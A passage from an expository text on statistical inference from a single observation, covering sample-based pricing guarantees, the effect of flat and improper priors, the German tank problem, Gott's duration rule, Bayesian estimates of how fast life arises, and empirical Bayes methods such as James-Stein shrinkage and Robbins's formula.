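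A larger improvement is possible under a stronger condition, the monotone hazard rate. It requires that a small price increase never lose a smaller fraction of the buyers willing to pay the current price as that price rises. The condition holds for uniform, normal and exponential valuations, and excludes distributions with heavier tails than the exponential. Huang and colleagues prove that setting the price at 85% of the sample then guarantees 58.9% of the best revenue. The table compares this rule with setting the price at the full sample.

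| Distribution of valuations | Share of best revenue from posting the sample | From posting 85% of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Almost identical for all buyers | 50% | 85% |
| Uniform from zero | 67% | 74% |
| Exponential | 68% | 68% |
| Share 1/(v + 1) would pay v or more | 50% | 47% |

If buyers are almost identical, setting the price at the sampled buyer's full value loses half the sales for a tiny gain in price, because half of all buyers value the guitar slightly less than that buyer did. A discount avoids this loss. In the last row, which does not satisfy the stronger condition, a discount lowers revenue.

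More elaborate rules do better still. Allouah, Bahamou and Besbes (2022), in *Pricing with Samples*, find that one sample can guarantee 64% of the best revenue under the monotone hazard rate condition. Two samples can guarantee 71% and ten can guarantee 80%, so the first observation contributes far more than any later one. According to Huang and colleagues, halving the remaining gap to the best revenue takes roughly 2.8 times as many samples under the same condition, and roughly eight times as many for regular distributions in general.

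A seller may instead know what share of buyers accepted one past price. Allouah, Bahamou and Besbes (2021), in *Optimal Pricing with a Single Point*, show that if exactly half of them bought, the seller can guarantee 85% of the best revenue under the same condition. If only 1% bought, the guarantee is 51%. The first figure is above 64% and the second is below it, but neither applies to a seller with n = 1, because learning the exact share of buyers who accept even one price takes many buyers.

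### When one sample guarantees nothing

All these guarantees depend on the shape of the distribution. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a buyer values the item at M with probability 1/M and otherwise at zero. The best price is M, which earns 1 on average. If M is a million, the sample is zero 999,999 times in a million, and a zero contains no information about M. A seller who uses the sample as the price earns, on average, one millionth of the best revenue. No other rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best revenue, because a seller who sees zero has to guess M and could be wrong by any factor.

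This distribution is not regular because its revenue curve is not concave. Revenue falls towards zero when slightly more than one buyer in a million accepts the price, whereas a concave curve would decline gradually. The contract that pays £1 million with probability 1% had the same problem.

For regular distributions, one observed valuation shows the rough scale of what buyers will pay, which yes-or-no answers cannot. *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) considers a seller who can offer prices to a series of buyers and learns only whether each one accepts. If valuations are exponential with an unknown mean, no fixed number of offers can guarantee any share of the best revenue, because the mean could be a penny or a million pounds. After observing one valuation, the seller can calculate a finite range that contains a nearly optimal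 price with high probability, and then search that range with further offers.

### Comparing one price with personalized prices

The best single price is a modest standard, because even a seller who knows the distribution loses the buyers who value the product below that price and undercharges those who value it above. *Personalised versus Posted Pricing from Samples* (Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Noordenbos, 2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing the seller's revenue with that of a firm that charges each buyer the most they would pay and so earns the mean valuation per buyer.

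Under the monotone hazard rate condition, posting the average of n sampled valuations guarantees a share of

(n/(n + 1))^(n+1)

of this revenue, and no rule can guarantee more, even with randomization. At n = 1 the share is 25%. It rises to 30% with two samples and 35% with ten, but can never exceed 1/e, or 37%, which is the most that a seller could guarantee with full knowledge of the distribution. One observation therefore provides about two thirds of what unlimited data would.

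In the proof for one sample, a sale occurs when the new valuation is at least as high as the sampled one, and the seller then receives the lower of the two. Each valuation is equally likely to be the lower, so the average revenue is half the expected minimum of two draws. The probability that both draws exceed x is S(x)², where S(x) is the probability that a single draw exceeds x. The monotone hazard rate condition implies that S(x)² is at least S(2x). Integrating over x shows that the expected minimum is at least half the mean, so the average revenue is at least a quarter of the mean.

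Heavier tails lower the guarantee. Kleer and colleagues also consider distributions whose tails fall at least as fast as x^(−α), with a matching condition on their shape. The best rule without randomization is still to set the price equal to the sample, which guarantees a share of (α − 1)/(4α − 2). This share is about 17% at α = 2 and 12.5% at α = 3/2, and it falls to zero as α approaches 1. A seller who knew the distribution could guarantee only 25% and 19% in those two cases, so most of the decline is due to the difficulty of serving such unequal buyers with a single price.

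### What a sound prior adds

A seller with a sound prior can earn more than these rules. Suppose the guitar maker's customers have exponential valuations with an unknown mean μ, and experience with similar guitars gives a prior in which 1/μ follows a gamma distribution with shape 3 and rate 600. The expected value of μ is then £300. After one customer's valuation x, the probability that the next customer will accept a price z is

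((600 + x)/(600 + x + z))⁴

and the price with the highest expected revenue is (600 + x)/3. If the prior is right, this earns £95 per customer on average. Posting the sample earns £75, and a maker who knew μ exactly would earn £110. A maker who used the prior and ignored the sample would charge £300 and earn £89, more than one who used the sample and ignored the prior.

A bad prior can be costly. If the mean valuation were only £50, the Bayesian maker would earn about £2.90 per customer, because the formula never gives a price below £200. Posting the sample would earn £12.50.

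In this example, charging a price equal to the observed valuation is a limit of Bayes rules. Suppose the maker knows that valuations are exponential, has a prior over the logarithm of μ, and wants to maximize the expected share of the best revenue. As the prior becomes more evenly spread, the expected share from charging z after observing a valuation of x becomes proportional to z/(x + z)², which is highest at z = x. Huang and colleagues use this fact to prove that no rule without randomization can guarantee more than e/4, or about 68%, of the best revenue under the monotone hazard rate condition.

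### An average over samples

The guaranteed half is an average over the samples the seller might have drawn. If valuations are spread evenly between £0 and £1,200, a sampled valuation of £600 is the best price and earns an expected £300. A sample of £1,140 sets a price that only 5% of customers would accept, so it earns an expected £57. A sample of £60 also earns an expected £57, because nearly every customer accepts but pays little. About 29% of samples lead to a price that earns less than half of the best expected revenue.

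Selling more guitars at the same price does not correct an unlucky sample. With a thousand customers at that price, the maker's revenue per customer will be close to its expected value, which could be £57. To come close to the average over samples, the maker would need to price many products, each from a fresh sample.

A maker who has seen one customer's valuation and has one customer left will receive either the full price or nothing. Both customers' valuations come from the same distribution, so unless ties are possible, the second is equally likely to be above or below the first. A maker who sets the price at the first valuation therefore has a 50% chance of selling nothing, whatever the distribution.

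## Priors that one observation cannot correct

The guitar maker who wrongly expected customers to value a guitar at about £300 could not correct that mistake after seeing only one customer. Critics of Bayesian inference at n = 1 object that the answer may come mostly from the prior, and that one observation is too little data to show that the prior is wrong. Many Bayesians respond by using a flat prior, which spreads probability evenly over all values and so appears to leave the answer to the data. But with one observation, a flat prior can affect the answer as much as any other prior.

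### A flat prior and a weak result

Suppose one trial estimates how much a drug lowers blood pressure on average. The estimate has a standard error of s, which is the standard deviation it would have across repeated trials, and it is exactly s above zero. Most researchers would call this weak evidence, because a drug with no effect would produce an estimate at least this large 16% of the time. Gelman and Yao (2020) point out in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* that a flat prior gives a normal posterior with mean s and standard deviation s. The probability that the drug works is then 84%, and a Bayesian should be willing to bet on it at odds of five to one. An estimate two standard errors above zero gives a probability of about 98%.

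Yao and Gelman expect such bets to lose money. Researchers usually plan studies just large enough to detect the effect they hope for, so true effects tend to be no larger than the standard error, s. Yao and Gelman therefore suggest that a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation s may be more reasonable. With this prior, the posterior mean is half the estimate, and the probability that the drug works is 76%. If that prior were right, someone who staked £5 to win £1 after every such estimate would lose an average of 44p a bet.

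A very wide proper prior does not solve the problem. With a normal prior centred on zero, the probability that the drug works is Φ(√w), where w is the weight on the estimate. If the prior standard deviation is 10s, w is 0.99 and the probability is still 84%.

A flat prior does this because it puts nearly all of its probability on enormous effects. If it ran from −1,000 to 1,000 points of blood pressure, it would imply a 99% chance that the drug changes blood pressure by more than 10 points, which no doctor would believe. *A default prior for regression coefficients* (2018) argues more generally that a flat prior in a statistical model inflates the estimated size of an effect and exaggerates the evidence about its sign.

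Flat priors on proportions can mislead too. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a person born in Monaco who knows nothing about the populations of countries and wants to compare Monaco's with that of the United States. If f is Monaco's share of the two populations combined, a flat prior on f gives a posterior density of 2f after she observes only her own birth. The probability that Monaco is the larger country is then 75%. Brewer and colleagues do not think this refutes the method, since any Bayesian model can give a bad answer after unusual data, and very few people are born in Monaco. Nearly everyone who reasoned this way about the two countries would be American and would reach the right conclusion, but that does not help the person from Monaco, who has no other data.

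### One captured tank

During the Second World War, the Allies used serial numbers on captured equipment to estimate how many tanks Germany was producing. Suppose the tanks are numbered 1 to N, and the Allies capture one, which is equally likely to be any of them. Its number is 60. The likelihood is 1/N if N is at least 60 and zero otherwise.

The maximum likelihood estimate is 60, the smallest possible total. This is almost certainly too low, because it is correct only if the Allies captured the last tank made. The average serial number is (N + 1)/2, so doubling the captured tank's number and subtracting one gives an unbiased estimate, 119. Its standard deviation is about 58% of N. The captured tank has at most a 5% chance of being among the first twentieth of those made. If it is not, N is less than 20 times its number, so the 95% upper confidence bound is 1,200.

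A Bayesian with a flat prior over all whole numbers gets no valid posterior. It would be proportional to 1/N, but the sum 1/60 + 1/61 + 1/62 + ... grows without limit, so no rescaling can make the total equal one. The usual remedy is to set a maximum for N, but the answer then depends on that maximum.

| Prior for N | Posterior median | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat up to 1,000 | 244 | 333 | 870 |
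| Flat up to 10,000 | 771 | 1,940 | 7,740 |
| Flat up to 1,000,000 | 7,700 | 103,000 | 615,000 |
| Proportional to 1/N, no maximum | 119 | infinite | 1,190 |

An analyst who capped the prior at a million tanks to be safe would get a posterior mean of 103,000 after seeing a tank numbered 60.

The last prior in the table is also improper, but it gives a proper posterior, proportional to 1/N². The prior is roughly flat on a logarithmic scale, so a total between 100 and 200 is about as likely under it as one between 1,000 and 2,000. Its 95% bound nearly equals the frequentist bound, because the posterior probability that N exceeds y times the serial number and the probability that a random tank's number is below N/y are both about 1/y. The posterior mean is infinite, however, so a commander who asked for the expected number of tanks would get no usable answer.

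The choice of prior soon matters less as the Allies capture more tanks. After two captures, even an unlimited flat prior gives a proper posterior. Suppose the Allies capture four tanks, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. The unbiased estimate is 74, and the posterior median under a flat prior is about 75. Raising the prior's maximum from 1,000 to 10,000 now changes the posterior mean only from 88.2 to 88.5.

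The wartime analysts usually had more numbers than tanks, because gearboxes, engines and wheels had their own markings. From two tanks with 64 road wheels between them, they estimated that Germany had made 270 Panther tanks in February 1944, and German records later showed 276.

### Predicting how long something will last

The same calculation applies to durations, with the present age in place of the serial number and the total lifespan in place of N. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of it while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If he had come at a random moment in the Wall's existence, there was a 50% chance that the moment fell in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, or 24 years. At the end, it would be a third as long, or two years and eight months. Gott told a friend that there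 was a 50% chance that the Wall's remaining life would fall between those limits. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* recounts that the Wall came down twenty years later.

Gott's general rule gives the probability that something will last at least Y times its present age from now as

1/(1 + Y)

The 95% interval for the remaining time runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age. In 1993 Gott used this interval to predict that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would last between 3 and 4,800 more years, and that the human species, at an age of 200,000 years, would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

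In a second paper with the same main title, Caves (2008) argues that the rule does not justify these forecasts. Imagine many walls with different lifespans, built at random times. Of all the walls now standing, half are in the first half of their lives, so the rule is correct for a wall of unknown age. But someone who knows that a wall is eight years old should compare it only with other walls that have reached that age. Let Π(t) be the prior probability that a wall lasts at least t years. The probability that a wall of age t lasts at least Yt more years is then

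Π((1 + Y)t) / Π(t)

The age rules out lifespans of less than eight years, and the prior determines the rest of the forecast.

This agrees with Gott's rule at every age only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that half of the walls that reach any given age go on to double it. No proper prior gives this form down to the smallest ages, because 1/t grows without limit as t approaches zero. Caves accepts the rule only for things with no identifiable timescale. Human lives have one, so the rule wrongly gives a 90-year-old a 50% chance of reaching 180.

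The likelihood in the tank problem has an additional factor of 1/N because the Allies capture one tank from a fixed number N. A visitor who arrives at a random time finds a wall with probability proportional to its total lifespan T. Caves's calculation includes this factor of T, which exactly cancels the corresponding factor of 1/T.

He also describes Gott's 1996 forecast about the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave a 10% chance of a win by 2005. If each of about 30 teams had an equal chance every year, the probability would have been 26%, however long the team had waited. The White Sox won in 2005, but one success does little to show which forecast was better. The fall of the Berlin Wall within the predicted limits is similarly weak evidence, because there was a 50% chance that it would fall outside them.

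Madore (2010), in *Sigma One*, interprets Gott's forecasts as estimates from a single observation of a quantity that cannot be negative. If values are uniform between zero and an unknown maximum, a margin of nine times the observation on either side contains the mean 95% of the time. Exponential data need a margin of 19 times the observation, according to Madore's own table, so assuming a uniform distribution is not conservative in that case, although he suggests it is likely to be.

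The doomsday argument uses birth order instead of time. Someone who is roughly the 50 billionth human treats that rank as a serial number and uses it to estimate N, the number of people who will ever live. Brewer and colleagues derive the tank problem's likelihood for this case, 1/N for every N at least as large as the birth rank. With a prior proportional to 1/N, the 95% upper bound is a trillion people. The statistician Radford Neal had argued that a birth rank should only rule out smaller totals, so the likelihood should not include the factor of 1/N. Under his likelihood, the same prior gives an improper posterior.

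People seem to choose a suitable prior for everyday predictions. In experiments published in 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum gave people a single figure, such as a man's age or the amount a film had earned so far, and asked them to predict the total. Typical answers were close to the Bayesian prediction based on the real distribution of lifespans or film earnings. People multiplied the figure they saw for films, whose earnings vary enormously, much as Gott does, but they predicted nearly the same lifespan for young men of different ages. The participants had heard of many films and many deaths, while scientists who study the origin of life know of only one case.

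### The origin of life on one planet

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable. Many scientists have inferred from this that life starts easily on planets like Earth. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) tests this inference with a simple model. In the model, life starts at random at a constant rate of λ times per billion years, so the probability that it has started within t billion years is 1 − e^(−λt).

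Their calculation allows for a selection effect. It took nearly four billion years for life on Earth to produce anyone who could ask how life began. If evolution always takes about that long, then anyone who asks lives on a planet where life started early, even if life hardly ever starts. Let Δt₂ be the longest that life could have taken to start and still produce observers by now, and let Δt₁ be the longest that it could have taken given the oldest evidence of life. The likelihood is the probability that life started within Δt₁, given that it started within Δt₂:

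(1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂))

When λ is large, both probabilities and their ratio are close to 1. When λ is small, life probably started only once, and that start was equally likely to come at any point in the longer period, so the likelihood is Δt₁/Δt₂. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, Δt₁ is 0.2 and Δt₂ is 3, so the early start favours high rates over low ones by 15 to 1. In their conservative cases, Δt₁ is 0.8 and Δt₂ is 0.9, and the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

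The likelihood levels off at low rates instead of falling to zero. Average waits of a trillion years and a trillion trillion years therefore explain the early start equally well, and only the prior can distinguish them. Spiegel and Turner compared three priors, each covering rates up to 1,000 per billion years. The table shows the probability that λ is greater than 1 in the optimistic case. The last two rows use a minimum rate of 0.001.

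| Prior | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in λ | 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| Flat in the logarithm of λ | 50% | 88% |
| Flat in 1/λ, the average waiting time | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Two of these priors, one flat in the rate and the other flat in the waiting time, sound equally neutral but lead to nearly opposite conclusions. Spiegel and Turner prefer the logarithmic prior because it favours no particular order of magnitude, but its result still depends on the minimum rate. With a minimum of 0.001, they put the probability that λ is below 1 at about 12%. With a minimum of 10⁻²², which corresponds roughly to life arising once in the observable universe, their formula gives nearly 40%. They also found that Lineweaver and Davis, who had earlier concluded that life is probably common, had implicitly used a flat prior, which produced most of that result.

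A second, independent origin of life would be much more informative, because our existence requires that life arose on Earth but not that it arose anywhere else. Suppose life had arisen separately on Mars within half a billion years of the planet's becoming habitable. The likelihood would then be multiplied by 1 − e^(−λ/2), which approaches zero as λ does. Under the logarithmic prior, the posterior probability that λ is below 1 would be about 1%, whether the minimum rate was 0.001 or 10⁻²².

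Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, accept that the prior dominates and ask what kind of evidence would change the estimate most. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.) They simulated the posterior before and after each possible discovery, and measured the change by relative entropy,

∫ P(λ) log(P(λ)/Q(λ)) dλ

where Q is the old posterior and P the new one. Evidence that life began even earlier would provide only a lower limit on λ. If life began within 10 million years, for example, a rate of 1,000 and a rate of 10,000 would explain this about equally well. Such evidence would teach almost nothing if laboratory experiments had already ruled out high rates. A survey of other Earth-like planets could provide a direct measurement, but how much it would be expected to teach again depends on the minimum rate in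 the prior. An astronomer who already expects to find life nearly everywhere would learn little by finding it.

### Minimum odds for a rapid start

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) looked for a conclusion that people with different priors could share. Spiegel and Turner had assumed fixed values for the time that intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping instead treated the evolution of intelligence as a second random process with its own unknown rate, and compared two extreme hypotheses: that life typically starts very quickly, and that it typically starts very slowly.

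Let T be the period during which Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years, and let t be the time, in billions of years, between the first oceans and the earliest evidence of life. Life must have started within t. Intelligence appeared about 4.4 billion years after the oceans, so it took between 4.4 − t and 4.4 billion years to evolve from the first life.

If both processes are very slow but happen to finish within T, every pair of durations with a sum below T is about equally likely. On a graph with one duration on each axis, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. The pairs that fit the evidence fill a square of area t², so the probability of the evidence is 2t²/T². If life starts almost immediately and only intelligence is slow, the probability is t/T. The second probability divided by the first is

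T/(2t)

This formula applies when the square fits inside the triangle, and a slightly more complicated one covers the remaining cases. Kipping shows that faster evolution of intelligence can only increase the ratio, so it is a minimum for any evolutionary rate. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) applies the same formula to newer evidence.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billion years | Minimum odds for a rapid start |
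|---|---|---|
| Microfossils from Western Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered microbial fossils from Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

Kipping rounds the first and third figures to 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. Scientists accept the Australian microfossils as evidence of life but dispute whether living things produced the carbon in the zircons. Nobody has found a fossil of the last universal common ancestor, the most recent organism from which all present life descends. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) describes how researchers estimated its age from differences between genes, using fossils and isotopes to calibrate the rate of change. Their 95% range is 4.09 to 4.33 billion years. Kipping's formula gives 8.4 to 1 at the recent end and 36 to 1 at the early end.

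Only the newest figure exceeds 10 to 1, a conventional threshold for strong evidence. Kipping found that this figure stays at or above the threshold for any remaining lifespan of the biosphere, even if an unknown civilization existed on Earth as early as 535 million years ago. If life began on Mars and then travelled to Earth, the minimum is 9 to 1.

These odds apply if a rapid start and a slow one were considered equally probable beforehand. Someone who thought a slow start 1,000 times as probable as a rapid one would still consider it 77 times as probable after accepting the newest date. The calculation also doesn't determine how slow a slow start would be. It is therefore consistent with Spiegel and Turner's result, whose optimistic case gave a similar ratio, 15 to 1. Kipping adds that the conclusion depends on the date of the common ancestor, and that life could start quickly under Earth's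 conditions and still be rare if few planets have those conditions.

### Whether the existence of life is evidence

All these calculations use the date at which life began, because the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the existence of life on Earth alone is not evidence of how easily life starts. Observers necessarily find life on their own planet, so the likelihood of that observation is 1 whether life starts easily or not.

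Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, rejects this argument. A statistician who wants to know whether a coin is fair after it lands heads three times uses the probability that result had before the tosses, even though the result is now certain. Whitmire treats life on Earth in the same way. He also argues that the typical time for life to start depends mainly on chemistry, while how long a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, so the two times are unlikely to be similar. To check this kind of reasoning, he compared the Earth's orbital period of one year with the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides. Only 38 were within a factor of ten of a year.

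That leaves two hypotheses, that life typically starts much sooner than the habitable period ends or that it typically starts much later. Life on Earth was almost certain under the first, while Whitmire puts its probability below 1/10 under the second. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the first hypothesis is above 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

The figure of 1/10 comes from the definition of "much later", not from any measurement. If the typical waiting time were a billion times the habitable period, the same reasoning would favour an easy start by a billion to one. The coin example also leaves out how the evidence reached the observer. Suppose a million people each toss a coin 20 times, and a listener hears from one person who got 20 heads, if anyone did. For a coin chosen in advance, 20 heads would be a million times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one. But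 the listener is certain to receive a report if all the coins have two heads, and has a 61% chance of receiving one if all are fair, so a report favours two-headed coins by only 1.6 to 1. Our position is closer to the listener's, because nobody chose Earth before life began there.

Brewer and colleagues reach a similar result for planets. If N planets are suitable for life and each has a probability p of producing observers, they find that the likelihood is proportional to

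1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million planets, the likelihood is almost the same for p = 1/100,000 as for p = 1/2. It is the probability that a person with one's exact memories exists, multiplied by the probability of being that person among all observers. Neal defends using the first probability alone, which rises in proportion to p, much as Whitmire's likelihood does. Brewer and colleagues object that someone who knew only that she existed could then conclude, from a logarithmic prior, that life almost certainly arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They also conclude that the early date of life on Earth does not rule out that life is very rare.

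*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) builds on Whitmire's argument, but its main result assumes less. Let n be the expected number of communicating civilizations in the observable universe. The probability that there is at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which has essentially the same form as Brewer and colleagues' likelihood. This probability is below 5% when n is below 0.051, so a theory that predicts a smaller n is hard to reconcile with our existence. This 95% lower limit does not depend on a prior. It also allows for humanity being alone, since if n were 0.051, the probability of a second civilization, given the first, would be under 3%.

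Their more optimistic result, a 97.6% probability that n is greater than 1, depends on a prior. They took it from an earlier study of the uncertainties in each factor, then removed every value of n below 0.051. Before this cut, the prior had about 24% of its probability below 0.051 and only about 2% between 0.051 and 1. A prior with more probability in that range would have given a less optimistic result.

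### Reporting more than one prior

A Bayesian who cannot justify a single prior can repeat the calculation with several and report all the answers. This is called a sensitivity analysis, and Spiegel and Turner's comparison of three priors is an example. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior, but the spread of answers depends on which priors the analyst thought to try.

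Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the handful of priors with a whole set and reports the range of posterior answers. For the person who scored 130 on the intelligence test, a psychologist might allow any normal prior with a mean between 95 and 105 and a standard deviation between 10 and 20. The posterior mean then ranges from 112.5 to 125.

Every prior that is symmetric around zero with a single peak there is a mixture of flat priors running from −k to k, for various values of k. For the drug with an estimate one standard error above zero, the probability that the drug works under one of these flat priors rises with k, from 50% when k is tiny to 84% as k grows without limit. Any mixture of them therefore gives a probability between 50% and 84%. A completely flat prior gives the highest probability, so a researcher cannot defend it as the cautious choice.

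But the set must exclude some priors. If it contains every possible prior, including those of people already certain that the drug works or that it does not, the range stays at 0 to 100% whatever the trial's result. Choosing the set is easier than choosing one prior, but it still takes judgement.

Some bounds apply to all priors because they limit how far the data can change the odds. An estimate is most probable when the true effect is exactly that size. So whatever prior someone has over the possible effects, an estimate z standard errors from zero can multiply the odds that there is some effect, rather than exactly none, by at most e^(z²/2), which is 1.6 for one standard error and 7.4 for two. Likewise, capturing a tank with the number 60 multiplies the odds of a total of 100 tanks, rather than 1,000, by ten. People with different priors can agree on these factors and still disagree about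 the final odds.

Different priors may also lead to the same decision. Suppose a commander will call for reinforcements if the probability of more than 200 enemy tanks exceeds 10%. After the capture of tank number 60, that probability is 30% under the 1/N prior, 57% under a flat prior up to 1,000, and 76% under a flat prior up to 10,000, so the commander would call for reinforcements under all three. A commander with a 50% threshold would call for them under the two flat priors but not under the 1/N prior. If the Allies then captured a second tank with a number below 60, the three probabilities would fall to 9%, 25% and 29%, and this second commander would not call for reinforcements under any of them.

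## Learning the prior from similar cases

A post office that weighs each parcel once still collects thousands of readings. Their spread shows how much parcels tend to differ in weight, which a clerk needs to know to choose a prior for the next parcel's weight. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. They estimate a prior from many similar cases, even if they observed each only once, and then use it to interpret each case's observation.

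### Stein's paradox

Pooling cases can reduce error even if nobody assumes that they are similar. Charles Stein's result for three or more normal means, which he found in the 1950s, needs only one reading of each. In 1961 he and Willard James published a simple estimator whose total risk is lower than that of the raw readings, whatever the true values are. The user first writes down a guess mᵢ for each of the k means. If every reading Xᵢ has variance σ², the estimate of the i-th mean is

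mᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)σ²/S)(Xᵢ − mᵢ), where S = Σ(Xᵢ − mᵢ)²

Every reading moves the same fraction of the way towards its guess. If the readings are far from the guesses, S is large and they hardly move.

Suppose the clerk weighs three parcels, each labelled 100 grams, on the scale with a standard deviation of 2 grams. The readings are 103, 98 and 101. S is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so each reading moves 4/14, or 29%, of the way towards 100, giving estimates of 102.1, 98.6 and 100.7. If the true weights were 101, 99 and 100, the estimator's total squared error would average 8.6 over repeated weighings, compared with 12 for the raw readings. If each label were wrong by 10 grams, the average would be 11.95, still slightly below 12.

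The estimator works because errors make readings more scattered than the true values. On average, S exceeds the sum of squared distances between the true values and the guesses by kσ². One reading cannot show how much of its distance from the guess is error, but several readings together give some indication.

The proof compares two effects of the correction, which subtracts (k − 2)σ²(Xᵢ − mᵢ)/S from each reading. Expanding the new squared errors and adding them up gives the raw error, which averages kσ², plus the square of the correction, which totals (k − 2)²σ⁴/S, minus twice the product of the correction and the raw error. For normal data, integration by parts replaces the average of (Xᵢ − θᵢ)g(X) with σ² times the average slope of g with respect to Xᵢ. The slopes of (Xᵢ − mᵢ)/S add up to (k − 2)/S, so the product averages (k − 2)²σ⁴E(1/S). The total risk is therefore

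kσ² − (k − 2)²σ⁴E(1/S)

which is below kσ² for any true values if k is at least three. With two means, k − 2 is zero and the estimator returns the raw readings. With one mean, no estimator beats the raw reading at every true value.

The guarantee covers unrelated quantities too. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss an example that combines the batting averages of 18 baseball players with the share of foreign cars in Chicago. If 40% of a sample of cars are foreign, shrinking towards the average of all 19 figures lowers the estimate towards 27%. But if the same sample is recorded as 60% domestic, shrinking lowers that figure too, towards about 28%, and the two estimates no longer add up to 100%. Shrinking lowers the expected total error whichever way the sample is recorded, but the two results cannot both improve the estimate for Chicago.

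Vassend and colleagues conclude that a person's estimate of one quantity can reasonably depend on whether they care about that quantity alone or about total error. They think this conflicts with the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. A Bayesian who thinks that cars and batting are unrelated minimizes expected total loss by estimating each separately, so pooling them brings no benefit. In practice the disagreement matters little, because pooling reduces error substantially only when the true values are close to the guesses.

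### Baseball averages

If the true values do resemble one another, James and Stein's estimator also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the true values vary around the guesses with an unknown variance τ². A Bayesian who knew τ² would move each reading a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the way towards its guess. The readings have variance σ² + τ², and Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, point out that (k − 2)σ²/S is an unbiased estimate of that fraction. Their formula for the average risk implies that the estimator achieves (k − 2)/k of the Bayesian's reduction in error. For the intelligence test, knowing the prior lowered the mean squared error from 100 to 69. A psychologist who knew the population's mean but not its spread could lower it to 72 by testing 20 people once each.

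Efron and Morris tested the method on the batting averages of 18 major league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. A batting average is the share of at-bats that end in a hit. They transformed the averages so that each had a variance of about 1, shrank them towards the overall average, and compared the results with how the players batted for the rest of the season.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of the season |
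|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .268 | .263 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The early averages moved 79% of the way towards the overall average. In the transformed units, total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players. In 1972, John Tukey had told a meeting of statisticians that such methods would not save more than 10% in practice.

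Efron and Morris chose this example to illustrate the method, and 18 players in one season cannot show how much it usually helps. But they did not pick the players to make shrinkage look good. They took everyone whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates, and they deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter whom they expected the method to handle badly.

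When observations differ in accuracy, the less accurate ones should shrink more. Efron and Morris also estimated how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest figure was 29% above its expected rate, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5% above. The next city was 21% above, with a standard deviation of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19% above.

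### Formulas that don't require a prior

James and Stein's estimator corresponds to a normal prior. Herbert Robbins, whose work on confidence intervals from one observation came up earlier, found a formula in 1956 that works for any prior when the data are Poisson counts. If f(x) is the share of all cases with a count of x, the average true rate among the cases with that count is

(x + 1) f(x + 1) / f(x)

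To derive Robbins's formula, let λ be a case's true rate. Multiplying the Poisson probability of a count of x, e^(−λ)λ^x/x!, by λ gives x + 1 times the probability of a count of x + 1. Averaging both sides over the prior and dividing by f(x) gives the posterior mean of λ on the left and the formula on the right. The right side contains f but not the prior itself, and anyone can estimate f by counting.

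Suppose 1,000 mountain rescue stations each report how many calls they received last night.

| Calls last night | Stations | Estimated nightly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 240 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 96 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 38 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.67 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |

The maximum likelihood estimate for a station that had no calls is zero. Robbins's formula gives 0.4, so we should expect about 240 calls tonight across the 600 quiet stations. A manager could not have worked this out from one night at one station. The estimates for the busiest stations are unreliable because they depend on a handful of cases. The estimate in the last row is zero only because no station had eight calls. A smooth curve fitted to the counts would give about 3.2 instead.

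Tweedie's formula is the equivalent for normal observations with known variance σ². If f is now the density of all the observations, the posterior mean after an observation of x is

x + σ² × (slope of log f at x)

The proof is similar. Differentiating the normal density with respect to x multiplies it by (θ − x)/σ². Averaging over the prior and dividing by f(x) shows that the slope of log f is the difference between the posterior mean and x, (E[θ | x] − x), divided by σ². For the intelligence test, observed scores are normal with mean 100 and variance 325. At 130 the slope is −30/325, and multiplying by σ² = 100 gives a correction of −9.2 points. The estimate is 120.8, as before, but the psychologist could have obtained it from a histogram of many people's scores without knowing anyone's true score.

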